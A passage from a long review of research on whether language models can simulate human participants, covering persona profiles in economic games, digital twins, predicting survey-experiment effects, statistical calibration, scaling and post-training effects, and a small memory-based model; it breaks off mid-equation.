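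An accurate description of a person can still mislead an LLM. Some features made predictions worse than having no profile at all. These included how readily people make promises about future payments and how often they reward others in public goods games, and how reliably they accept profitable offers in bargaining games. All three sound relevant and come from published research. The LLM may assume that a person who makes many promises is cooperative, even though promises in the public goods game are not binding.

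Earlier data helped identify the useful features. The features' rankings on the old and new designs correlated at 0.88 in public goods, 0.77 in bargaining and 0.89 in money requests. Depth of strategic reasoning, the idea behind Manning and Horton's instructions, ranked fifth of seven features in money requests on both sets of designs. It still improved the predictions, and one choice per person is little evidence for judging it.

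The choice of features depends partly on the model used as the simulator. With GPT-5.1 instead of the smaller GPT-5 mini, the procedure selected different features in all three families. In bargaining, GPT-5.1 scored 91.6 without a profile and 95.2 with one, a difference too small to be sure of. In public goods, it scored −9.3 without a profile and 58.6 with one.

The new designs also shared some rules with the games that supplied the profiles. Some public goods games let people talk, reward or punish one another, and each simulated game used only profiles from games that allowed the same things. In money request games, profiles came only from games with the same bonus rule. Group size, stakes and the range of numbers could all be new, but the experiment doesn't show whether predictions would hold if, say, punishment were introduced among people whose behaviour had been recorded only without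 it.

### Scoring one design at a time

For money requests, the main score pools all games with the same bonus rule, which can hide requests assigned to the wrong games. Na and colleagues therefore also compared each simulated request with what people chose in that particular game. On a scale from 0 (the lowest request allowed) to 1 (the highest), simulated requests were closer to people's without a profile (0.27 away) than with the best feature (0.32 away). A second measure, which mostly reflects how often the simulated request exactly matches a person's, also favoured no profile. It implies matches of roughly 31 per cent without a profile and 24 per cent with the best feature.

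The profile improved predictions of the overall mix of requests, but there is no sign that it improved predictions of how requests differ between games. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict the effect of a rule change.

The test puts profiles at a disadvantage, however, because it uses single simulated requests instead of a distribution for each game. Suppose three people ask for 10, 15 and 20. A simulator that always says 15 is off by 3.3 on average, while one that picks at random from those three numbers, and so matches the distribution exactly, is off by 4.4. The test therefore favours simulators that vary little. Manning and Horton ran 100 simulated plays of each game, scored each game separately, and found that their instructions helped. Running the profiles 100 times per game would show whether the profiles help too.

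This doubt doesn't apply to the public goods games, because their main score already compares simulated and human outcomes within each of the 40 designs. The rise in that score from −1.0 to 65.5 is therefore the strongest result in the study.

### Moving to a different kind of game

Na and colleagues also gave simulated players profiles from a different family of features. The table compares the best single feature from each family with no profile.

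| Profiles from | Simulating public goods | Simulating bargaining | Simulating money requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65.5 (own family) | No clear difference | Better |
| Bargaining | No clear difference | 77.5 (own family) | Better |
| Money requests | Worse (−68.0) | No clear difference | 73.5 (own family) |

Profiles from another family never did as well as a family's own. The worst result came from using money-request profiles for public goods, which scored −68.0, compared with −1.0 for no profile. Adding the second feature only raised this to −43.4. A likely reason is that these profiles describe people as sensitive to their own payoffs. In a money-request game that means reading the rules carefully, but in a public-goods game an LLM may take it to mean keeping one's money and letting others pay. A description can therefore be correct for the same person in both games and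 still lead to a wrong prediction in one of them.

Na and colleagues suggest that the richness of the records also matters, because a public-goods profile draws on many rounds of play, while a money-request profile uses a single number. The two improvements in the table are consistent with this suggestion, but both are in money requests, where the score pools different games. Some of the gain may come from variety alone. Text of the same length about a stranger's skills and hobbies also improved the money-request score, by about a fifth as much as the best feature did.

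Manning and Horton made a smaller change of this kind, using games about sharing money. They started with six published games in which one person chooses between two divisions, such as 600 for oneself and 400 for the other person, or 300 and 700. Their instruction included ratings from 1 to 10 for how much the player cares about the total, their own share and equality. A computer searched for three sets of ratings that together matched people's choices. They then used the same ratings in other games.

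| Games | Average error, plain GPT-4o | Average error, with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The six games used for fitting | 42 points | 20 points |
| 20 published two-stage games, first player | 52 points | 17 points |
| The same games, second player | 29 points | 15 points |
| Eight new games with three players | 26 points | 21 points |

Errors are in percentage points of the share of people choosing an option. With new people and a third player, the improvement fell to about a fifth. People also split fairly evenly in seven of the eight new games, so always predicting an even split might have done as well as the ratings.

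Predictions therefore held best for new people and new payoffs within one kind of game, and even there the size of the gain depended on the scoring method. The gain was small when a third player was added, and in a different kind of game predictions ranged from somewhat better to much worse. Nothing in the profiles showed in advance whether predictions would improve or worsen, and Na and colleagues could tell only because they had human data from the game they were simulating.

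## Whether models predict experiments and people they have not seen

Much of the practical interest in simulated participants is in using them for surveys and social experiments. A health agency may want to know which of three messages will persuade the most people to get vaccinated, or a company who will object to a new fee. Nobody can list all such questions and draw some at random, as Manning and Horton did with their games. Researchers usually compare an LLM with people on one set of studies and hope that it will also match people on other studies.

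### What a match with human data can hide

Leakage is one reason the match may not extend, as an experiment with digital twins illustrates. A *digital twin* is an LLM given a lot of information about a particular person so that it can answer as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins for the default effect, which is people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published version of the experiment but not in a newly designed one, so running only the classic version would have suggested that twins share this human tendency. The researchers think the twins did better on the classic version because the LLM had read about it.

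Another danger is to expect an LLM to generalise as a person would. Hullman and colleagues point out that we expect someone who can define a metaphor to recognise one in a text, but LLMs that can define one often fail to recognise it. They also cite researchers who found that LLMs behave like people in trust games and concluded that LLMs could be used to study human trust more broadly. That inference might be reasonable for a person, but it needs a separate test for an LLM.

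A model can also predict most answers correctly and still lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose 50 of 100 tenants and 60 of 100 homeowners would donate to a charity, and an LLM is right about 90 people in each group. If it mistakes ten non-donors for donors among the tenants, and ten donors for non-donors among the homeowners, it predicts 60 donors among the tenants and 50 among the homeowners, which reverses the difference. This is an extreme case, but in a simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, labels with 90 per cent accuracy biased an estimate by roughly 30 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

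### Correcting a model with human data

Many researchers respond by making the LLM resemble people more closely, through better prompts or further training, and then using its answers in place of people's. Hullman and colleagues call this approach heuristic, because an LLM that matches people in the cases checked may still make systematic errors in others. They consider it useful for exploratory work, such as choosing which experiments to run with people, but not for confirming a hypothesis.

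The alternative is *statistical calibration*, which uses the LLM's answers but estimates their error from a smaller sample of human ones. In its simplest form, the corrected average is

*M*all + (*H*sample − *M*sample)

Here *M*all is the model's average for everybody, and *H*sample and *M*sample are the human and model averages for the people who also answered in person. Suppose an LLM predicts that 60 per cent of 10,000 people would donate. Of a random 400 asked in person, 50 per cent say they would, but the model had predicted 61 per cent for that group. The corrected estimate is 60 + (50 − 61) = 49 per cent. Applying the correction separately to tenants and homeowners would remove the bias that reversed the difference between them.

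This gives an unbiased estimate even if the model is poor, as long as the people in the sample represent the rest. But a poor model makes the estimate less precise, possibly less precise than one based on the human answers alone. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* likewise focuses on ways to use model predictions without substituting them for people, because substitution is unreliable.

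Calibration requires human data from the setting of interest, so it doesn't show that a model can predict a new setting without such data. To test this, researchers have to compare the model's predictions with results that could not have been in its training data.

### Predicting the effects of experiments

Only one of the 53 comparisons in the review mentioned earlier tested novel scenarios in this way. It was an early version of a study of American survey experiments. In a typical survey experiment, people see one of several messages and then all answer the same question. The *treatment effect* is how much a message shifts the average answer.

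In the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered experiments with nationally representative samples. They had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans would after reading each message, then compared its average answers across messages, as one would with human participants. Its predictions of 476 treatment effects correlated with the real effects at 0.85. The published version, in *Nature* in 2026 with Ashokkumar as lead author, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants and also reports a strong correlation.

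The correlation remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so recall of the results cannot explain most of its success. But GPT-4 had probably read about similar messages and questions, so this is evidence about new experiments of a familiar kind. The correlations were lower across the 606 effects in a second archive, made up of 15 megastudies that each compare many treatments at once.

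The working paper described GPT-4 as equalling or surpassing human forecasters, while the published version describes it as about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. This is a demanding comparison because pooling cancels much of the forecasters' individual error. In the megastudies, GPT-4 did about as well as pooled forecasts from experts. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) had found much the same on one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with that study's results at 0.89, and the combined forecasts of 119 experts at 0.87.

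Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts worked better than either alone. This suggests that GPT-4 and human forecasters make partly different mistakes, and that one of them picks up something about what sways Americans that the other misses.

### The right order and the wrong size

Bickley reports that GPT-4's predicted effects were also about twice as large as the real ones. Correlation does not measure this kind of error. If three messages really shift opinion by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 points, and a model predicts 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, the correlation is perfect. These predictions would correctly identify the best message, but they could badly mislead somebody deciding whether it is worth its cost.

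The size of a model's error varies, so halving all its predicted effects would not reliably correct them. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) had three LLMs stand in for the 522 participants in an experiment on political headlines. Participants rated how accurate each headline seemed, from 0 to 10, and some also saw a label with an AI system's assessment of it. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings came from seeing labels, and how well each model predicted which headlines and political groups the labels would affect most.

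| Who rated the headlines | Variation due to labels | Correlation with people's changes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.1% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 16.8% | 0.72 |

Gemma's correlation was almost as high as GPT-5.2's, although it understated the overall effect of the labels. Llama's was still fairly high, although the overall effect of the labels on Llama was more than fifty times as large as on people. Llama also did not reproduce people's tendency to trust headlines from their own political side more than those from the other side. GPT-5.2 came close to the human results on every measure, but this is a single experiment, and without the human ratings nobody could have known which model to trust.

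Exaggerated effects are a particular problem when the true effect is zero. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison by Cui and colleagues covering 156 experiments in psychology and management. LLMs reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects in the right direction and with statistical significance. They also produced significant effects in up to 83 per cent of cases where people had shown none. Each figure is the highest for any model tested. If a single model had both rates, its simulations would be about equally likely to give a significant result whether or not people showed the effect, so that result would be useless for deciding whether the effect exists.

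Accuracy also depends on the subject. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, the share of main effects that LLMs reproduced fell from 77 to 42 per cent for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a similar pattern in 319 field experiments, where GPT-4 picked the right outcome about 78 per cent of the time but did worse on studies of gender and studies outside the West. The experiments had already been published, so leakage may have inflated the 78 per cent.

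### Chiron on experiments kept out of its training

Ye and colleagues tried to correct the size of predicted effects by training Chiron on virtual respondents that match the published averages and spread. They tested it on 15 social science experiments kept out of this training. Chiron predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 38 of 42 cases (90.5 per cent).

Chiron's predictions of effect sizes were off by 0.224 on average, compared with 1.254 to 3.895 for leading general-purpose LLMs. Effect sizes here are in *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group.

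A model can make errors as large as those of the general-purpose models even when it gets the averages exactly right. Suppose people in two groups give average ratings of 4.0 and 4.3, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Cohen's d is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2, a small effect. If an LLM's simulated participants have the same averages but a standard deviation of only 0.3, Cohen's d is 1.0. LLMs' answers vary too little, so much of Chiron's advantage may come from producing a realistic spread. That is an improvement, but it doesn't necessarily mean that Chiron better predicts how the experiment affects people.

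Whether an error of 0.224 is small depends on how large the real effects were. If they averaged 0.6, Chiron's predictions contain a good deal of information, but if they averaged 0.2, always predicting no effect would have done slightly better. The figure comes from only 25 effects in eight of the studies. The underlying Qwen model may also have been trained on text about the experiments that were kept out of Chiron's training, so these results are weaker evidence about new experiments than GPT-4's results on unpublished ones.

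### Why good averages do not give good predictions of individuals

All of these results concern averages over hundreds or thousands of people. Predicting one person's answer is much harder, even for a model that predicts the average effects exactly.

Suppose a thousand people read each of the three messages that shift opinion by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 points, and answers to the same message have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Individual differences largely cancel out in the averages, which are typically within about 0.05 points of their true values, so the order of the messages is clear. But the messages account for only about 1 per cent of the variation between individual answers. A model that predicted each message's average perfectly, but used no other information about the readers, would have a correlation of 1 with the average effects and only 0.11 with individual answers.

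To do better, a model has to account for why two people who read the same message respond differently. That requires regularities about people as well as about messages, and a model can learn one kind without the other. It can also produce the correct mix of answers without learning regularities about people. If half the people answer 2 and half answer 6, a simulation that swaps the two groups' answers has the right mix but the wrong answer for every person.

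*BehaviorBench* tested 20 models and found that general-purpose LLMs predicted the average more accurately than behavioural foundation models, but understated how much people differ. The behavioural foundation models preserved more of that variety, but were often worse at predicting which person gives which answer.

### Digital twins

Digital twins are meant to supply the missing information about individuals. In one earlier study, researchers built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. They reported that the twins predicted people's answers to a large social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

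The experiment on the default effect was part of a much larger test. Peng and colleagues built twins by giving GPT-4.1 a person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics such as personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new preregistered studies in which 1,784 of these people and their twins answered the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job.

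The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between a twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, if the twin's answer is 6 and the person's is 5, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's for each outcome.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
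|---|---|---|
| None, answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, GPT-4.1 answers | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly higher than the 0.734 that GPT-4.1 scores with no information about the person, and random answers score 0.629. Even without that information, GPT-4.1's correlation was slightly above zero, because people sometimes saw different versions of a question, as they did with the messages in the example above.

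The full set of answers raised the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only demographic facts might predict 3 for both, while a model given the full answers might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

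The earlier interview study's result was more encouraging partly because of how it calculated correlations. It correlated each person's answers with their twin's across questions, whereas Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people for each question. If nearly everybody agrees that honesty matters and dislikes queues, a model's answers can correlate well with each person's across questions even if it gives the same two answers for everyone and so doesn't distinguish between people. The correlation across people is the relevant measure for predicting who will vote for a candidate or buy a product.

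A correlation of 0.20 also limits what twins can add through statistical calibration. With the best possible weighting and unlimited twins, 100 human answers would give an average about as precise as one from 104 human answers alone. At a correlation of 0.7, the average would be about as precise as one from almost 200.

### Five ways in which twins differ from people

Peng and colleagues' registered plan covered the outcomes and basic performance measures. They then searched the results for systematic errors and found five. These errors are therefore better supported as descriptions of this dataset than as general laws about twins.

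1. Twins are too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to what GPT-4.1 said without any personal information (a distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to what their own humans said (0.252).
2. Twins rely on stereotypes. They were closer still, at 0.132, to versions of themselves that knew only the 14 demographic facts.
3. Twins represent some groups better than others. Accuracy tended to be higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
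4. Twins lean towards certain opinions. They trusted other people more than their humans did, were more accepting of algorithms in hiring, and found online advertising less intrusive.
5. Twins are too rational and know too much. They answered factual questions about fees almost perfectly and missed some well-known biases in how people choose.

The twins' averages were off as well, by 0.35 standard deviations per outcome. The average of eight to ten people picked at random would typically be about as close. Adding more twins wouldn't help, because they tend to share the same errors.

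The twins did somewhat better on questions about conflict, helping others and personality, and worse on politics and on questions where one answer sounds more respectable. No version of the twins, including those built on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had a correlation above 0.232. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1.

Some of the same errors appear in opinion polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center test in which surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. We would expect both errors if twins rely on stereotypes and vary too little.

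The result for Republicans need not conflict with the study of treatment effects, where Bickley notes slightly better accuracy for white and Republican samples. A model can be wrong about how many Republicans support a policy and still be right about how far a message will move them. Accuracy was lower for Black Americans in the study of opinions and for non-white samples in the study of treatment effects.

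In *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Science News, September 2026), Gupta also reports that digital twins don't yet reproduce the views of the people they represent. The article may describe the same research as Peng and colleagues' paper, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Elections allow a test without leakage if the simulation is run before the vote. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated polls with same-day averages of real polls in 14 races. In predicting the margin between the two parties, the simulated polls had a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for the real polls. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result, and with 14 races some of the gap could be chance. Still, the simulated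 polls were not wildly wrong, which fits the pattern that models predict totals better than they predict individuals.

### Carrying one person's behaviour to another task

Most of the information in these twins came from questionnaires. What somebody did in one task may be a better guide to what they will do in another, but the data behind Centaur don't link the same person across experiments, so Centaur could not learn such connections. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, collected data that do. They had 591 people complete tasks from two of four categories:

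- repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs, as with slot machines ("bandit" tasks)
- choices that weigh risk, reward and delay
- learning categories and judging similarity
- social tasks, which were a public-goods game, an ultimatum game, and dividing money between oneself and another person

Cross-Centaur is a model trained to read a description of one task and everything a person did in it, then predict the same person's choices in a second task. The table shows the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) when the two tasks came from different categories. Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose LLM without this training.

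| Task to predict | Qwen3-14B | Centaur | Cross-Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.883 | 0.828 | 0.787 |
| Risk, reward and delay | 0.735 | 0.802 | 0.720 |
| Categories and similarity | 0.819 | 0.875 | 0.809 |
| Social | 1.181 | 1.204 | 1.160 |

Cross-Centaur predicted best in every row, including for people it had not trained on. The gains depended on seeing that same person's behaviour in the first task, so they did not come only from learning what people in general do in the second. Centaur did worse than the general-purpose LLM on everything except the bandit tasks, which suggests that training on single experiments did little to help it use one task to predict another.

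But the gains are small. For social tasks, Cross-Centaur typically gave a person's choice a probability of 31.3 per cent, compared with 30.7 per cent for Qwen3-14B. For bandit tasks, the figures were 45.5 and 41.4 per cent. As in Centaur's earlier tests, the model also received the person's previous choices in the task it was predicting, which makes the first task less important. Predicting a person's first move in an unfamiliar game would be a harder test.

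Ye and colleagues report larger gains for Chiron, which predicts some of a person's answers from their other answers or their writing. Its average accuracy across 29 areas of behaviour was 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose LLMs. Chiron was not trained to predict behaviour in four of these areas, but all four are questionnaires, like many of the areas it did train on, and three are also among the sources for the part of Chiron that measures traits. Predicting someone's answers to a new personality questionnaire from their answers to an old one is useful, but both ask people to describe themselves. Cross-Centaur's smaller gains come from predicting what people do when the task itself changes, which is closer to what a rule of social behaviour would have to do.

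## Whether larger models and more data bring predictions closer to people

Not every kind of scaling brings a model's predictions closer to people. This matters because a supporter of the view that enough data recovers the rules of behaviour could attribute these modest results to models that were too small or had seen too little. Scaling can mean giving a model more parameters, more training text or more records of behaviour. It can also mean using a newer generation of model, which has usually had more post-training as well.

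### More parameters and more text

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, compared 85 base models that had the same design but were trained on different amounts of text from the same web source. The models had 0.2 to 12 billion parameters. Model size and the amount of text together determine the *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The researchers tested the models' predictions of how groups in 17 countries and territories answered the World Values Survey, what people chose in Psych-101, and what Americans said in 2019 in a survey that had followed them since 1986.

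On all three tasks, error fell with compute in a regular way, which the researchers describe by

log *L* ≈ *α* + *β* log *C*

Here *L* is the error, *C* is the compute, and *β* sets how fast the error falls. If *β* were −0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the remaining error by about 21 per cent. Compute accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in error on Psych-101, 88 per cent on the long-running survey and 85 per cent on the World Values Survey. Base models therefore get better at predicting people with more compute, even without being trained for that task.

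Predictions can improve regularly but slowly with scale. On the long-running survey, the best of 35 larger public models predicted 65 per cent of answers correctly. Ziems and colleagues estimate that another five percentage points would take more than 1,000 times the compute, and that accuracy would never pass 77 per cent.

Some of their other projections look too hopeful. They calculate that 83 times the compute could reduce the error for Myanmar from a KL divergence of 0.48 to nearly zero. This assumes that the divergence falls by 0.25 with every tenfold increase in compute, but that trend would soon make it negative, which is impossible. If −0.25 is instead the *β* in their formula, 83 times the compute would leave a divergence of about 0.16. They also estimate that 40 times the compute would raise accuracy on one gambling task from 72 to 90 per cent, which is possible only if people's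 choices in that task are at least 90 per cent predictable.

The subject of the training text seems to matter as well as the amount. Models that did better on general tests of knowledge and reasoning also predicted Canadian opinion better. General ability accounted for 60 per cent of the differences in accuracy between models for Canada, but 6 per cent for Pakistan. The relationship was generally stronger for places whose cities appear more often in web text. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model can become much more capable without learning much more about people who rarely appear in its training text.

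Ziems and colleagues expect no improvement from scale alone on at least a third of the tasks in Psych-101. Predictions improved most on slot-machine problems in which each machine's payoff is stable and independent of the others. They did not improve at all on one task, where payoffs are correlated and people can use what they learn about some options to judge others. They also improved little on several tasks about risk. The researchers then trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on Psych-101 itself. Larger models still had no clear advantage on four of the five problem tasks they examined.

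Model size matters more for unfamiliar tasks than for familiar ones, at least after training on behaviour. Oh and Gobet found that models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters could match a 70-billion-parameter baseline on new participants in familiar experiments. Larger models had a clear advantage on experiments outside the training data. A researcher who tests only on new participants could therefore choose a model that is too small for new settings.

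*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models with up to 405 billion parameters on 20 datasets of moral, economic and other questions. A model scores 0 if it treats all answers as equally likely and 100 if it matches the human percentages exactly. If 70 per cent of people choose one of two answers, a prediction of 58 per cent scores about 40. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, but the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached only 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

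### More records of behaviour

Behavioural datasets can grow by adding people or kinds of experiment. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) varied the number of people, training models on increasing shares of the participants in 170 studies. The researchers then tested the models on other participants in those studies and on 40 studies left out of training. With one training method, a model trained on 10 per cent of the data predicted individual answers in the unseen studies better than GPT-4o did.

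So a model can learn something useful for new studies from fairly few people. But every training set in this comparison came from the same 170 studies, so the result doesn't show how many different studies a model needs. That number matters more to anyone who hopes that training on a variety of studies will separate general rules from local ones.

*BehaviorBench* trained two LLMs on a varied set of 649,394 examples from economic games, personality surveys and published research. Predictions of how answers are distributed across a population improved by 46 to 63 per cent, while predictions of individuals improved by only 4 to 12 per cent. The training examples were separate from the test examples, but the training targeted the same abilities that the benchmark tests. The gains are therefore mostly evidence of better predictions on new cases of familiar tasks.

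### What post-training changes

Most people use post-trained models, and so do most simulations of human subjects. Binz and colleagues measured how post-training affects predictions of people's responses with Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 that contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. They compared base models with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images. The base model predicted people's responses better in almost every comparison.

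They expressed the difference between the two models' negative log-likelihoods in each experiment as Cohen's d, then averaged over experiments. The average was 0.11 for instruction-following models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that process images. These effects are small. The last column below shows how often a score drawn at random from the base model's results would be better than one drawn from the other model's, if the scores follow a bell curve.

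| Qwen generation | Cohen's d for instruction tuning | Base model's score is better |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 | 50.6% of the time |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 | 51.1% |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 | 53.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 | 54.5% |

A small effect can still matter for a simulation. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, a d of 0.16 would lower the probability a model typically gives to a person's choice from, say, 60 to 55 per cent.

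The gap between base models and assistants grew with each generation, but the base models also improved, so newer assistants don't necessarily predict people worse than older ones did. Overconfidence alone doesn't explain the loss from post-training. If the models had only become surer of the same answers, their most likely answer would have been right as often as before, but it was right less often.

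Giving models details about the participant hardly helped. Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses, and the effects ranged from −0.02 to 0.02. The effects were this small even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. The models' input already included the participant's earlier choices, which may reveal much of what such details would add. The details might help more in predicting a participant's first choice.

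Further training can also improve predictions when it aims to predict people. On Psych-201 tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better than its base model did, with a d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10, so the true effect is plausibly between about 0.08 and 0.48). This is better evidence of generalisation than the original Centaur study provided, because that study tested only a few new tasks. The effect is also larger than the harm from ordinary post-training.

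### Where post-training helps

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that how much post-training harms predictions of people's decisions depends on whether those people have already interacted with each other. They used 120 base models, each paired with its post-trained version, to predict 10,050 decisions in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated two-player games. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. When both models in a pair received the same plain text, the base model was still the better predictor five times as often as the post-trained one, so the prompt format doesn't explain the result.

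The post-trained model won 57 of 71 comparisons in games that people play only once and 62 of 90 for choices between lotteries. The same reversal appears within the longer games. In bargaining, post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

Shapira and colleagues think post-training favours behaviour that people approve of. Someone who opens a negotiation may well behave as a textbook recommends, but after two insulting offers the same person may reject a profitable one out of spite. Human raters are unlikely to reward a model for spite, so post-training may make such responses rarer. Another possible reason is that textbooks often cover one-off games, while the history of a long game is always new. The participants were playing against LLMs, mostly without knowing it, so these histories may also differ from those of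 games between two people.

This helps to explain why *SimBench* seems to contradict Binz and colleagues. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13 on *SimBench* as a base model and 28 after instruction tuning, but *SimBench* contains only single questions, with no history. The two scores also aren't fully comparable, because Hu and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned models to state a percentage for each answer but read the base models' probabilities directly. Even on these questions, instruction tuning improved predictions where most people agree and made them worse where people are divided.

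### Predicting people who are too rational

More capable models can also fail by predicting the choice that people ought to make. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked LLMs to predict which of two gambles people had chosen in 9,831 problems. They counted the gamble with the higher expected value as the rational choice, so a 60 per cent chance of $10 beats $5 for certain. The table shows results when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

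| Predictions from | Correlation with expected-value choices | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's choices correlated with expected value at only 0.48. The more capable models came close to perfect rationality, while their correlation with people levelled off at a little over 0.6. Reasoning also made the predictions too definite. For Llama 3 70B, it raised the correlation with people but increased the squared error from 0.114 to 0.163. If 60 per cent of people choose a gamble, a model that predicts everybody will choose it has a squared error of 0.16. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were closer to the human choices.

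A second experiment suggests where this bias comes from. People saw what somebody had chosen and inferred what that person liked, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.97. In making such inferences, people tend to assume that others choose rationally. A model trained on what people write may therefore have learned how people explain one another's choices rather than how they choose. This is a serious problem for extracting rules of behaviour from text, because more text of the same kind would contain more of the same explanations.

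These were models from 2024, but later ones show a similar tendency. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, asked people and models to judge how 121 board games, most of them new, would turn out before anyone had played them. For the games where the researchers could estimate the outcome of perfect play, that outcome accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in people's judgements, compared with 38 per cent in GPT-4's, 50 in o1's, 71 in o3's and 82 in GPT-5's. The models' judgements got closer to people's up to o3, then further away with GPT-5.

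This pattern makes sense if people are only moderately good at a task. A model that starts out worse than people becomes more like them as it improves, until it surpasses them and begins to move away. A very capable model could in principle still imitate a less capable person, but Collins and colleagues found it hard to get GPT-5 to judge games as a novice would.

The effect should be strongest where there is a correct answer. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. Updating a probability has a correct answer, while how much risk to accept is a matter of taste. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models with a reasoning mode choose more rationally than those without, across model families and sizes. In business experiments on ordering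 stock and forecasting demand, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that LLMs reproduced human biases but came closer than people to the best decisions.

However, newer models are not always less like people. The table compares three tasks from *BehaviorBench*, which includes models from 2026. The game error is the average distance between a model's prediction and a person's next move on a scale from 0 to 100.

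| Model | Economics contest, correct answers | Error in repeated games | Hidden personality answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 18.1 | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.6% | 21.1 | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.8% | 22.0 | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 19.3 | 45.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.2% | 17.7 | 49.0% |

The newer GPT models are much better at economics than GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, but worse at predicting repeated games. Claude Opus 5 predicts those games better than its predecessor. All the newer models are slightly better at predicting a person's answer to one personality question from their other answers. The variety of predictions has hardly improved. Averaged over nine tasks, the spread of Claude Opus 5's predictions was 53 per cent of the human spread, compared with 54 per cent for its predecessor and 93 per cent for Centaur.

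### A small model built from principles of memory

A very small model can test whether predicting people well depends on scale alone. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) built a model called CORE with 452,608 parameters, about 150,000 times fewer than Centaur. It was trained on no general text, only on transcripts of experiments, which it converts into speech sounds.

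CORE's memory is a table of numbers, *H*. At each step *t*, CORE takes an input *x*ₜ and computes a key *k*ₜ, which works like a label for finding the memory again. It also computes forgetting factors *α*ₜ and learning rates *β*ₜ, all between 0 and 1. It then updates the memory:

*H*ₜ = *H*ₜ₋₁ diag(*α*ₜ) + diag(*β*ₜ) *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

*v*ₜ = *x*ₜ − *H*ₜ₋₁ diag(*α*ₜ) *k*ₜ

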